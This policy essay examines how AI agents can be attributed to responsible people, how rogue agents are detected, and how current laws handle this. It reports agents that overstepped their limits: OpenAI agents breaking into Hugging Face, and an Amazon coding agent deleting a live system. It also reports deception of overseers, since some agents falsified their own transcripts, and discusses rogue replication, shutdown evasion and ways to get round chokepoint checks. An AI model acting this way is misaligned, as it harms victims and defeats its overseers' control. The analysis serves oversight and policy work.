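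Someone can observe every detail of a fraud committed by an anonymous agent and still have nobody to sue. Ruining the agent's reputation doesn't return the victim's money, and no preventive system stops everything. The paper limits its thesis to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud, breach of contract and negligent harm, and treats the other three approaches as useful additions.

This is right about most lawsuits, which need a defendant, but "only" is too strong. A court can order a registrar to suspend a fraudulent website's domain name while the owner is still unknown. In many countries, a fund compensates people injured by drivers who can't be traced. In both examples, the law acts on an identified party other than the wrongdoer. Incidents involving agents could be handled similarly, with Wayfare or its insurer paying the hotel first and then deciding whether to pursue the customer.

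The paper also acknowledges that the definite person on record may be a straw, not the person responsible.

The Hugging Face breach shows another limit of tracing. By 21 July the public knew which legal person had run the agents, without a court order, but the legal consequences remained unclear. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent."

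Schneier asked in August why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the breach to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988, which also escaped from an experiment. A reader replied that prosecutors had been able to prove intent in that case, and that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. The objection is reasonable because Morris released his program deliberately, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose to enter Hugging Face's systems. The Philadelphia tip raises the same problem, since a law against knowingly misleading the police is hard to apply when no person knew about the false statement.

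A civil claim for negligence wouldn't require intent, but Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless and that the carelessness had caused a loss. Most of the evidence would be in OpenAI's own logs of what the agents did and what its staff noticed. A victim who has traced an incident to a deployer knows whom to sue, but still needs the deployer's instance records to prove the case. Courts should be able to order the deployer to preserve these records as soon as the incident is traced to it.

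Attribution errors can also be dangerous outside the courts. Schneier suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. For five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the public knew that a capable group of agents had broken into a major AI platform, but nobody had publicly identified the source. If officials had relied on a forged label or a fingerprint that pointed to the wrong country, they could have accused a foreign government of an attack that came from an American company's test. Such an accusation should rest on several independent pieces of evidence, preferably including access to the suspected deployer's records.

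## Telling a rogue agent from an ordinary one

Tracing starts after somebody has noticed a harm, but detection should happen before a rogue agent has done much damage. Suppose an agent with no credentials asks the hotel in Lyon for twelve rooms at two in the morning. It may be outside anyone's control, or it may belong to an honest developer who never set up request signing.

### Three kinds of rogue agent

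Rogue agents differ in who, if anyone, is responsible for them. No one is responsible for an ownerless agent. An impostor uses credentials that belong to someone else. A wayward agent has genuine credentials and a real deployer, but does something the deployer never intended, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

| | Ownerless agent | Impostor | Wayward agent |
|---|---|---|---|
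| What gives it away? | It can't prove that anyone answers for it | The deployer has no record of starting it | Its actions don't fit its task |
| Who can check? | Any service | The deployer, using the service's records | Mainly the deployer |
| What level of identity does the check need? | None, only proof that somebody answers | The instance | The instance, in the deployer's own records |

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts rogue activity by the boundary that an agent crosses. Agents have broken into systems and out of them, but full escape and infiltration as an insider remain hypothetical. This classification helps someone who guards a system, but it doesn't show them whom to contact about an agent. A fully escaped agent would probably be ownerless, or an impostor for as long as its stolen accounts worked.

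If an agent does something that nobody entitled to direct it wanted, someone has to detect and stop it, whatever the cause and whether or not we call it rogue. Some people object to using that word for any of these agents. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computing professor, who thinks the agents in this summer's incidents did what their training had taught them and blames lax security. He may be right about the cause.

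### Ownerless agents

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines software that compiles a newsletter from the web and sells it. If the record of who owns the software disappears, it goes on publishing and collecting payments. Agents may also start other agents that nobody asked for, and some owners may deliberately cut their link to an agent, for instance to avoid tax. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a more alarming possibility, "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown.

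To rule all of these out, the hotel needs to know that somebody is responsible for the agent, but not who. Chan and colleagues note that a binding can reveal as little as the fact that a real person is responsible. The anonymous credentials that Rescorla and Barnes propose might be enough, since they show a website only that the bot belongs to some set. The set could be "agents whose principal has answered a message this month".

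An ID alone doesn't prove that anyone is responsible for an agent. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry that would give agents permanent identities, preferably tied to a security chip. The design allows for human operators but doesn't require them, and the field for an operator's email address is optional, so an agent could have a valid registration and no owner. This is reasonable given Drake's main aim, which is to make it expensive for one party to pose as thousands of agents, but such a registration wouldn't help someone who needs to contact a person responsible for the agent.

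### Impostors

A test for ownerless agents can miss an impostor, because someone is responsible for the credential it uses, even though that person knows nothing about the impostor. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that even a scripted program can use an authenticated agent's identity, so a valid credential doesn't show that an AI model is involved, let alone whose model it is.

Comparing the instances that services saw with those that Wayfare started is more useful than also asking for the user's name, which would only produce the name of another victim. Suppose hotels send Wayfare a nightly list of instance IDs and times. One night's lists include an instance that Wayfare never started, and another that was still making requests at 02:14, although Wayfare had shut it down at 23:50. Either somebody has stolen a key or Wayfare's records are wrong, and Wayfare should investigate both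 possibilities.

If the requests carried only Wayfare's company signature, the hotels might count 41,300 requests where Wayfare counted 41,290, and it would be hard to tell which ten were false. The lists reveal little private information, because Wayfare already knows about every genuine visit. But they won't expose an attacker who hijacks a genuine instance, since both sides will have recorded the same visits. To catch such an attacker, Wayfare has to look at what the instance did.

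### Wayward agents

In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division was given a routine bug to fix. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, and doing so caused a 13-hour outage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that AI companies test models thoroughly before release but pay too little attention to what happens afterwards. The paper argues that when an institution's own authorized agent goes wrong, the difficulty is recognizing that it has stopped doing what people wanted. Attribution isn't the problem in such cases, because everyone knows which system is running.

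Identifying such an agent to outsiders gives them little more than a number to call. Wayfare must do the rest, and it needs a current list of its instances and their tasks so that it can compare each instance's actions with its task.

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners, who favoured two warning signs: an agent does far more than its task requires, or it uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. An agent that maps a hotel's internal network to book one room shows both. These signs are based on expert judgement. When the paper was published in June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed loss of control they could use to test them.

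A deployer can also lose track of its own agents. Reid and colleagues warn that instances an organization believes it has shut down may keep running. These instances' actions can still be traced to the organization, but nobody there is monitoring them. Wayfare could look for such instances by comparing its list of instances with its cloud bills. If the listed instances account for 4,000 hours of computing and the cloud company charges for 4,600, something else may be running. Reid and colleagues also recommend caps on resources, the number of agents and total spending, which would limit the damage even if nobody checked the bills.

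### What a missing credential proves

The hotel can't see Wayfare's lists or bills, so it knows only that the agent asking for twelve rooms has no credentials. How strongly this suggests that the agent is rogue depends on how many ordinary agents also lack credentials.

Let r be the share of agents that are rogue, m the share of rogue agents that lack credentials, and u the share of ordinary agents that lack them. Rogue agents without credentials then make up rm of all agents, and ordinary agents without credentials make up (1 − r)u. The chance that an agent without credentials is rogue is the first group divided by both groups together:

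P(rogue | no credential) = rm / (rm + (1 − r)u)

Nobody knows the real values, but suppose for illustration that one agent in 100,000 is rogue and 90% of rogue agents lack credentials. Then 10 million agents would include 100 rogue ones, 90 of them without credentials.

| Share of ordinary agents without credentials | Ordinary agents without credentials | Rogue agents without credentials | Chance that an agent without credentials is rogue |
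|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 2,000,000 | 90 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 90 | About 1 in 110 |

If an investigator spent ten minutes on each agent without credentials, finding the 90 rogue ones would take about 333,000 hours in the first case and 1,700 in the second.

On the open web, the share of ordinary agents without credentials is probably well above 20%. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT's signed its requests. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP addresses that a website could check. The index counts products rather than visits, so the share of unsigned visits could be lower than 29 in 30. But if it were 29 in 30, and 90% of rogue agents also sent unsigned requests, an agent without a signature would be very slightly less likely to be rogue than the average agent.

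The hotel can't always tell which visitors are agents. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that many agents look like people by IP address and user-agent string. The hotel also can't simply demand credentials from everything automated because, as Chan and colleagues observe, traditional software has no IDs and extending an ID system to all of it may be infeasible. But if the hotel exempts ordinary software, an agent without credentials could write a script to make the request for it.

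The number of ordinary agents is growing quickly too. Fortune (2026) reports HUMAN Security's estimate that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, to roughly 80 times its earlier level. If the number of ordinary agents grew 80-fold while the number of rogue agents stayed the same, a missing credential would be about 80 times weaker as evidence that an agent is rogue.

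The value of m can change as well. The more services demand credentials, the more reason a criminal has to steal or buy them for an agent. If only 30% of rogue agents lacked credentials, the chance of 1 in 110 would fall to about 1 in 330. Careless issuers make credentials even less informative. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. If the same happened with agent credentials, lacking one would be slight evidence that an agent isn't rogue.

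### Checks at chokepoints

A missing credential is worth acting on where nearly every legitimate customer has one. That could soon be true of agents that use banks, cloud providers and companies that make synthetic DNA. Hadfield and colleagues would likewise ask more of agents that want to open a bank account, rent AI chips or synthesize biological materials than of agents doing everyday errands.

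An agent can evade a hotel website's check on agents by posing as a person, but a bank checks people's identities too. Rogue agents may also be more common among the customers of banks and companies that rent out chips, since an escaped agent needs money and computing power more than a hotel room. If one in 1,000 agents trying to rent chips were rogue, and the other figures stayed at 90% and 0.1%, an agent without a credential would have a 47% chance of being rogue.

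Even if only 1 in 110 agents without credentials is rogue, a cloud company can reasonably turn them all away, because an honest customer can come back with a credential. But it shouldn't call the police on those odds. On the open web, where 20% or more of ordinary agents have no credentials, even turning them away is excessive, because websites would shut out two million ordinary agents to stop 90 rogue ones.

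Payment companies are already building such checks. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks involved see that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is similar. Akamai, which sells tools for managing bots, expects adoption to take time and require investment from everyone involved. Until most honest agents use these systems, a shop can't conclude much from an agent's failure to use them.

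Model providers are another possible chokepoint. Bollinger and colleagues argue that the most capable agents must send each step of their reasoning to one of a few cloud companies, and their interviewees had more confidence in watching this traffic than in any other method. But customers can currently buy access to these companies' models under a pseudonym, and a rogue agent's use of computing power looks much like other automated traffic. An agent running an open-weight model on hijacked computers would avoid this chokepoint altogether.

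Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent without a bank account could likewise bypass the banks by using cryptocurrencies, which have no identity layer and no way to reverse a payment. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly asks for it. This training could restrain a misbehaving agent built by a careful developer, but not an ownerless agent whose last owner had trained the refusal out of it.

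Checks at chokepoints also burden honest users. Chan and colleagues expect that if useful services admit only agents from certified deployers, people will feel pressure to use those deployers, even ones that log too much or don't work in their language. They suggest limiting the requirement to a small number of high-risk services. Base rates also support this limit, because a missing credential is most informative at those services.

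### Whether anyone still answers

A credential can outlast the person behind it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a piece of design fiction in the form of a technical standard from 2035, describes agents on a blockchain where nobody can shut them down. When an owner dies, the agent keeps trading and hiring. In more ordinary cases, an agent's key could keep producing valid signatures after a start-up closes or a developer stops reading an old email account.

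A binding is live if the principal, or someone acting for them, still responds and can intervene with the agent. One way to check is to make credentials expire unless the principal renews them. If a credential lasts 30 days and the principal disappears at a random moment, the agent keeps a valid credential for 15 days on average and 30 at most.

The weakness is that an agent with its owner's password and payment card could renew its own credential for years. The access token in Drake's example lasts only an hour, but the agent can fetch the next one without human help, and the agent's underlying identity never expires. A short-lived token therefore doesn't show that the owner is still there.

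Alternatively, the registry could challenge the principal at an unpredictable time, or after a complaint, and suspend the agent if nobody replied. Drake's system includes a challenge, but it requires the agent to sign a random value with its security chip. This proves that the chip is present, so a chip in a forgotten server would pass. A useful challenge has to reach a person on a device that the agent doesn't control. The registry could also ask that person to confirm which instances are running, which might reveal forgotten ones.

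A challenge detects an absent owner sooner than renewal does and is harder to automate, but both burden small operators. A company with night staff can reply in minutes, whereas someone who runs an agent at home may be on a plane. An honest person who misses 2% of weekly challenges has about a 65% chance of missing at least one in a year (1 − 0.98⁵²). If the registry suspended agents only after two misses in a row, the chance of suspension would be about 2%, if the misses were independent. Two weeks in hospital would cause two misses in a row, so people should be able to name a deputy, and the registry could lower an agent's spending limit before suspending it.

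Challenging each person once, instead of once per agent, would also help. Reid and colleagues cite a finding that the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had only about 17,000 identifiable human principals, or about 88 agents each. At a minute per answer, a person would spend 76 hours a year answering weekly challenges for 88 agents, but only 52 minutes answering one challenge a week for all of them.

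Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates, as a model for keeping costs down for people who run their own agents. Automation made those certificates easy to adopt, but a test of whether a human is still there wouldn't work if the answers were automated. A registry could issue and replace credentials automatically but require a human to answer an occasional challenge. Monthly renewal is probably enough for an agent that books hotel rooms. An agent that rents a thousand chips should face a challenge at the start and another whenever its use jumps.

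Most owners who don't answer a challenge will be asleep, ill or on holiday, so silence doesn't prove that an agent is ownerless. Under Fagan's proposal for ownerless agents in the cloud, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody would become the new owner. Governments or charities could pay a bounty for taking over agents that weren't otherwise worth having. This would make someone responsible for abandoned agents, but if a registry declared Ruth's agent ownerless after one missed message, a stranger could claim it along with her card details and travel plans. The registry should suspend the agent first and allow a long notice period before anyone else can take it.

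## What governments need to know

Governments often want information about agents before anything has gone wrong. An inspector may want to know which companies to visit, and a labour ministry whether agents screen most job applications. Officials also want to explain accidents and identify suspects after attacks. Chan and colleagues call all of this "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

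If a register linked every agent to a person, the inspector still couldn't use it to find out who had trained a model, and the ministry couldn't use it to count the applications agents had rejected. Of these three tasks, only the search for a suspect depends on a private person's name.

| What officials want to know | What the record has to identify | Is a private person's name needed? |
|---|---|---|
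| Who can build and run powerful agents? | Model providers and large deployers | No |
| How many agents act in each sector? | Nobody, only totals by sector and model | No |
| What went wrong? | The deployer, and the instance in its logs | Rarely |
| Who ordered this attack? | The directing person | Yes, for one case at a time and through a court |

### Companies and counts

A list of the companies that build and run powerful agents would be short and expose little about private people. It should include companies that use such agents only internally. Chan and colleagues think visibility may be particularly important when banks or cloud companies build agents for their own use. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release, so a list of products on sale would have missed it. The list should also include deployers as well as model developers, because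 deployers can add tools and software that make a model more dangerous than it was when its developer tested it.

Counts can help governments detect harms that no single victim would notice. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that finds, interviews and hires people for a company. Any bias might become clear only across hundreds of employers. A labour regulator could look for it using the number of applications agents screened on each model and the number of people they rejected from each group.

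The totals have to distinguish jobs from instances. Ruth's request for wedding rooms was one job but involved 201 instances, so counting only instances would greatly overstate how much work agents did.

A regulator may not even need a full count. If employers report that agents screened 400 of 1,000 randomly chosen applications, the estimate for the whole sector is 40%, with a margin of error of

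1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 3 percentage points

The margin is about the same for a sector with a million applications as for one with a hundred million. Small totals can still reveal people's identities. If a published table showed that one agent had handled an adoption enquiry in a small town, neighbours might guess whose it was. Statistical offices routinely merge or hide such figures, and a regulator could do the same.

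### Incident reports in California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a "frontier model", which is one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which can be:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage
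- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This is a high bar. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and presumably cost far less than $1 billion. It might qualify as deception, since some of the agents falsified their own transcripts, but OpenAI could argue that the falsifications were small. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police almost certainly wouldn't qualify.

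The reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The last item shows whether the developer was also the deployer. The form has no item for the name of any other deployer, the instance or the user.

Suppose an agent that Wayfare built on an OpenAI model caused several deaths after Wayfare lost control of it. OpenAI would have to report this within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if more people were in imminent danger. Wayfare has the logs and could report voluntarily, as any member of the public can, but it would not have to. The state would therefore depend on OpenAI, which would know less about what happened.

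It would be better to add the deployer's name, the model version and the instance IDs to the form, and to require whoever runs the agent to preserve those instances' logs, so that officials could check the company's account. Developers' first explanations can be wrong, as OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack seems to have been. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't require it to. Officials wouldn't need to learn Ruth's name, because Wayfare could replace it with a code before handing over the logs.

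The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary with anonymized totals. Officials may also pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention other companies that use the same model. Secrecy is reasonable while attackers can still exploit a flaw, but those companies need a warning too. The warning could name the model and the flaw without naming the deployer that had the accident.

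New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four required items for both states' reports, so New York will get the same information sooner. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are also exempt from public records law.

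### New York's register of developers

New York will also keep a register of large frontier developers, which California's law doesn't provide for. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without first filing its names, addresses, major owners and three contact people. It must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if important details change.

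Registration opened on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny. A week later, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Requiring three contacts is sensible, because one may be unavailable. But their job is to answer government bodies' questions about the law, and the disclosure section doesn't require them to be able to stop a model. The state will publish the list of companies without the contacts, so the night porter in Lyon couldn't call them. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is at most 0.07% of the annual revenue of any company the register covers, although other penalties may apply.

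The register should show who builds the most powerful models, but it will show much less about who runs agents on them. Wayfare doesn't have to register, and neither does a small company that runs 100,000 agents on an open-weight model.

### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require large online platforms to admit agents that users have authorized, provided the agents' providers register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The bill defines a "provider" as whoever operates or offers the agent, so Wayfare would be the provider for Ruth's bookings. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending in the Senate's commerce committee.

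The main aims are competition and consumer protection. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) says in a summary of the draft that registration would keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as the quiz app that collected Facebook users' data for Cambridge Analytica.

CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that the draft bill would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The June draft of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* requires less. It would direct the FTC to make rules ensuring that a request on a user's behalf is "a verifiable request", and NIST to find or develop standards for checking an agent's identity and registration. A platform could satisfy this by confirming that the account's owner had authorized the agent, and no clause would require Wayfare to give the government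 Ruth's name.

The draft would put some private individuals on the register, though, because its definition of a provider includes a user who runs an agent only for themselves. If Ruth ran OpenClaw on her laptop, she would have to register with the FTC before it could use a large platform's agent interface, while Wayfare's customers wouldn't have to register. The government would learn the names of people who run agents at home, including those whose agents only buy groceries. A pseudonymous entry with a working contact would be enough for these people.

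The vetting may also be less strict than it sounds. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and it or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate them. A dishonest provider might have access for several months before being evaluated.

The draft would require agents to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to the user on request, except for records the user had told the agent to delete. This exception protects Ruth's privacy, but it would also let a fraudster erase evidence that investigators need. An amendment could require providers to keep a sealed copy of the records for a few months and open it only under a court order.

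Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. Such agents could avoid the register by using the ordinary login page, so the register would mostly contain providers with little to hide.

The same day, Warner announced a companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act. It would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, modelled on aviation's, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Voluntary reports could capture near misses that fall below California's and New York's thresholds, but careless companies may not send any.

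### China's platform and standards

China's internet regulator has called for a central platform for registering agents. Bengio and colleagues report that the regulator's 2026 guide would let people look up an agent's developer, how it is deployed, the interfaces it uses, its declared capabilities and its compliance certificates. These fields don't include the user's name, so an inspector could use the platform to check what an agent was supposed to do, but not to identify a suspect. China's national identity layer, which keeps users' names and agent records at separate agencies, is meant for identifying suspects.

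A national standards committee is also developing two standards, *Agent Identity Code* and *Agent Identity Management*. They would cover registration, credentials, and identifiers for both an agent's software package and each running instance. None of the American laws and bills above provides for a common instance identifier, although the AI AGENT Act might lead to one through NIST.

### The government's own agents

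In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system that would include AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the idea to a digital birth certificate. Cossa was talking about government systems, not a register of everyone's agents. Agencies have no shared way to establish which agent is requesting data and what it may do. Cossa's office planned to start testing tools in the autumn.

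A government can identify its own agents more easily because it runs the agents, the networks and the databases. If one agency's agent asks another agency for a satellite image, the second agency needs to know which instance is asking, which agency runs it and what it is allowed to see. The government can require this information from its own staff's software without affecting anyone else's privacy.

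NIST's work also falls well short of a register. The first project in Booth and colleagues' concept paper is limited to use within companies. NIST's AI centre launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative this year. Standards like these affect what a later law could require, even though they don't collect anyone's name. For example, if companies all recorded instances in the same format, a regulator could compare two deployers' logs after an accident.

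| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Level it reaches | What officials still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Model provider | Which deployer and instance were involved |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Model provider, with owners and contacts | Who runs agents on the models |
| AI AGENT Act | In committee | Deployer, and people who run their own agents | What unregistered agents do |
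| Chinese regulator's platform | Called for in a 2026 guide | The agent's developer | Who is using the agent |
| Chinese identity standards | In development | Software package and instance | Who is using the agent |
| US intelligence identity system | Tests planned for autumn 2026 | Government agency and its agents | Anything about private agents |
| NIST's agent identity work | Under way, voluntary | None by itself | Everything, until someone adopts the standards |

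None of these instruments would show how many jobs agents do in each sector. This gap is strange, since these totals would be the least intrusive information to collect.

### The case for naming everyone at once

None of them would let an official enter any agent's code and immediately see a person's name, either. Estonia's agent code would come closest, but only for people who register. The case for a universal register with instant lookups has three premises: agents do harm faster than courts can act, attacks cross borders faster than court orders, and some attackers work for hostile governments, so a country needs to know at once who is attacking it.

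An attack by AI agents may be over before a court can issue an order. In the Hugging Face breach, about 58 hours passed between the first theft of data from a production server and the last action that Hugging Face could reconstruct. But the agents were using stolen credentials, and Hugging Face needed an emergency phone number at OpenAI more than it needed anyone's name. A register of deployers could supply that number just as quickly.

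The police need a person's name urgently when the person remains dangerous after losing the agent. If someone has used an agent to buy the ingredients for a poison gas, closing his account leaves him with the ingredients, and the police need his address that night. An emergency rule could require whoever holds the name to give it to the police at once, and require the police to justify the request to a judge within, say, 48 hours. Everyone else's name would stay sealed. A universal register would instead open every user's records to instant lookup. If 50 million people in a country used agents and the police needed 5,000 names a year, that would be 10,000 people's records for each name they needed.

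Borders are also an obstacle, since a request to a foreign court can take months. A register would remove that delay only if governments opened their registers to one another. If 50 countries did so and each authorized 2,000 officials, 100,000 people could look up anyone. If one in 10,000 of those officials misused their login or had it stolen each year, all the names would be exposed ten times a year. Governments could check each foreign request first, but that would bring back the delay.

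Preserving the evidence is more urgent than revealing who is behind an agent. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime already treats these as separate steps. One country can ask another to have data preserved quickly, for at least 60 days, while it prepares a formal request to see the data. If deployers honoured such preservation requests at any hour, logs would no longer expire because a court was slow.

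The threat from hostile governments is the weakest argument for a register. A foreign intelligence service won't register its AI agents under its own name. It can leave them unregistered, steal a registration code or pay someone else to register them. Unregistered agents would stand out only if nearly all honest agents had registered, and an intelligence service can get a valid registration more easily than most criminals can. An official who trusted a stolen code could accuse an innocent person or the wrong country. Even a correct identification may be of little use, because governments rarely hand over their own officers for trial.

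### What the register would cost

A register of everyone who uses agents would be a target for hackers. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Someone who stole a register of agent users could match it with stolen website logs and learn which officials had asked about debt, illness or a new job. A hostile government could benefit more from the register than the police did.

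*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* connects this risk to an older dispute over "exceptional access", a way for governments to read encrypted messages. Security researchers objected that it would create a concentrated target for attackers, add complexity, and set a precedent for other governments. The paper argues that splitting the records between two agencies answers the objection about a concentrated target and partly answers the one about complexity, but it concedes that the objection about precedent remains.

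A single register with instant lookups would address none of the three. Dividing it between two agencies would make it safer, but an official would then have to ask both, and each would need time to check the request. Removing those checks would make lookups fast again but would remove most of the protection against misuse.

A government could also find new uses for a register it built to stop attacks. It might let the tax office search it, then the immigration service, and later the police unit that watches protesters. Parliament could forbid this at the start, but a later parliament could change the law, and reusing an existing register costs very little. SB 53 allows only staff with a specific need to know to see reports about developers' internal use of models, although those reports don't have to name any user. It would be hard to keep a similar limit on a register that every police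 force could search at any hour. Recording each lookup and telling people about it afterwards would deter a curious officer, but it wouldn't stop a government determined to use the register against its critics.
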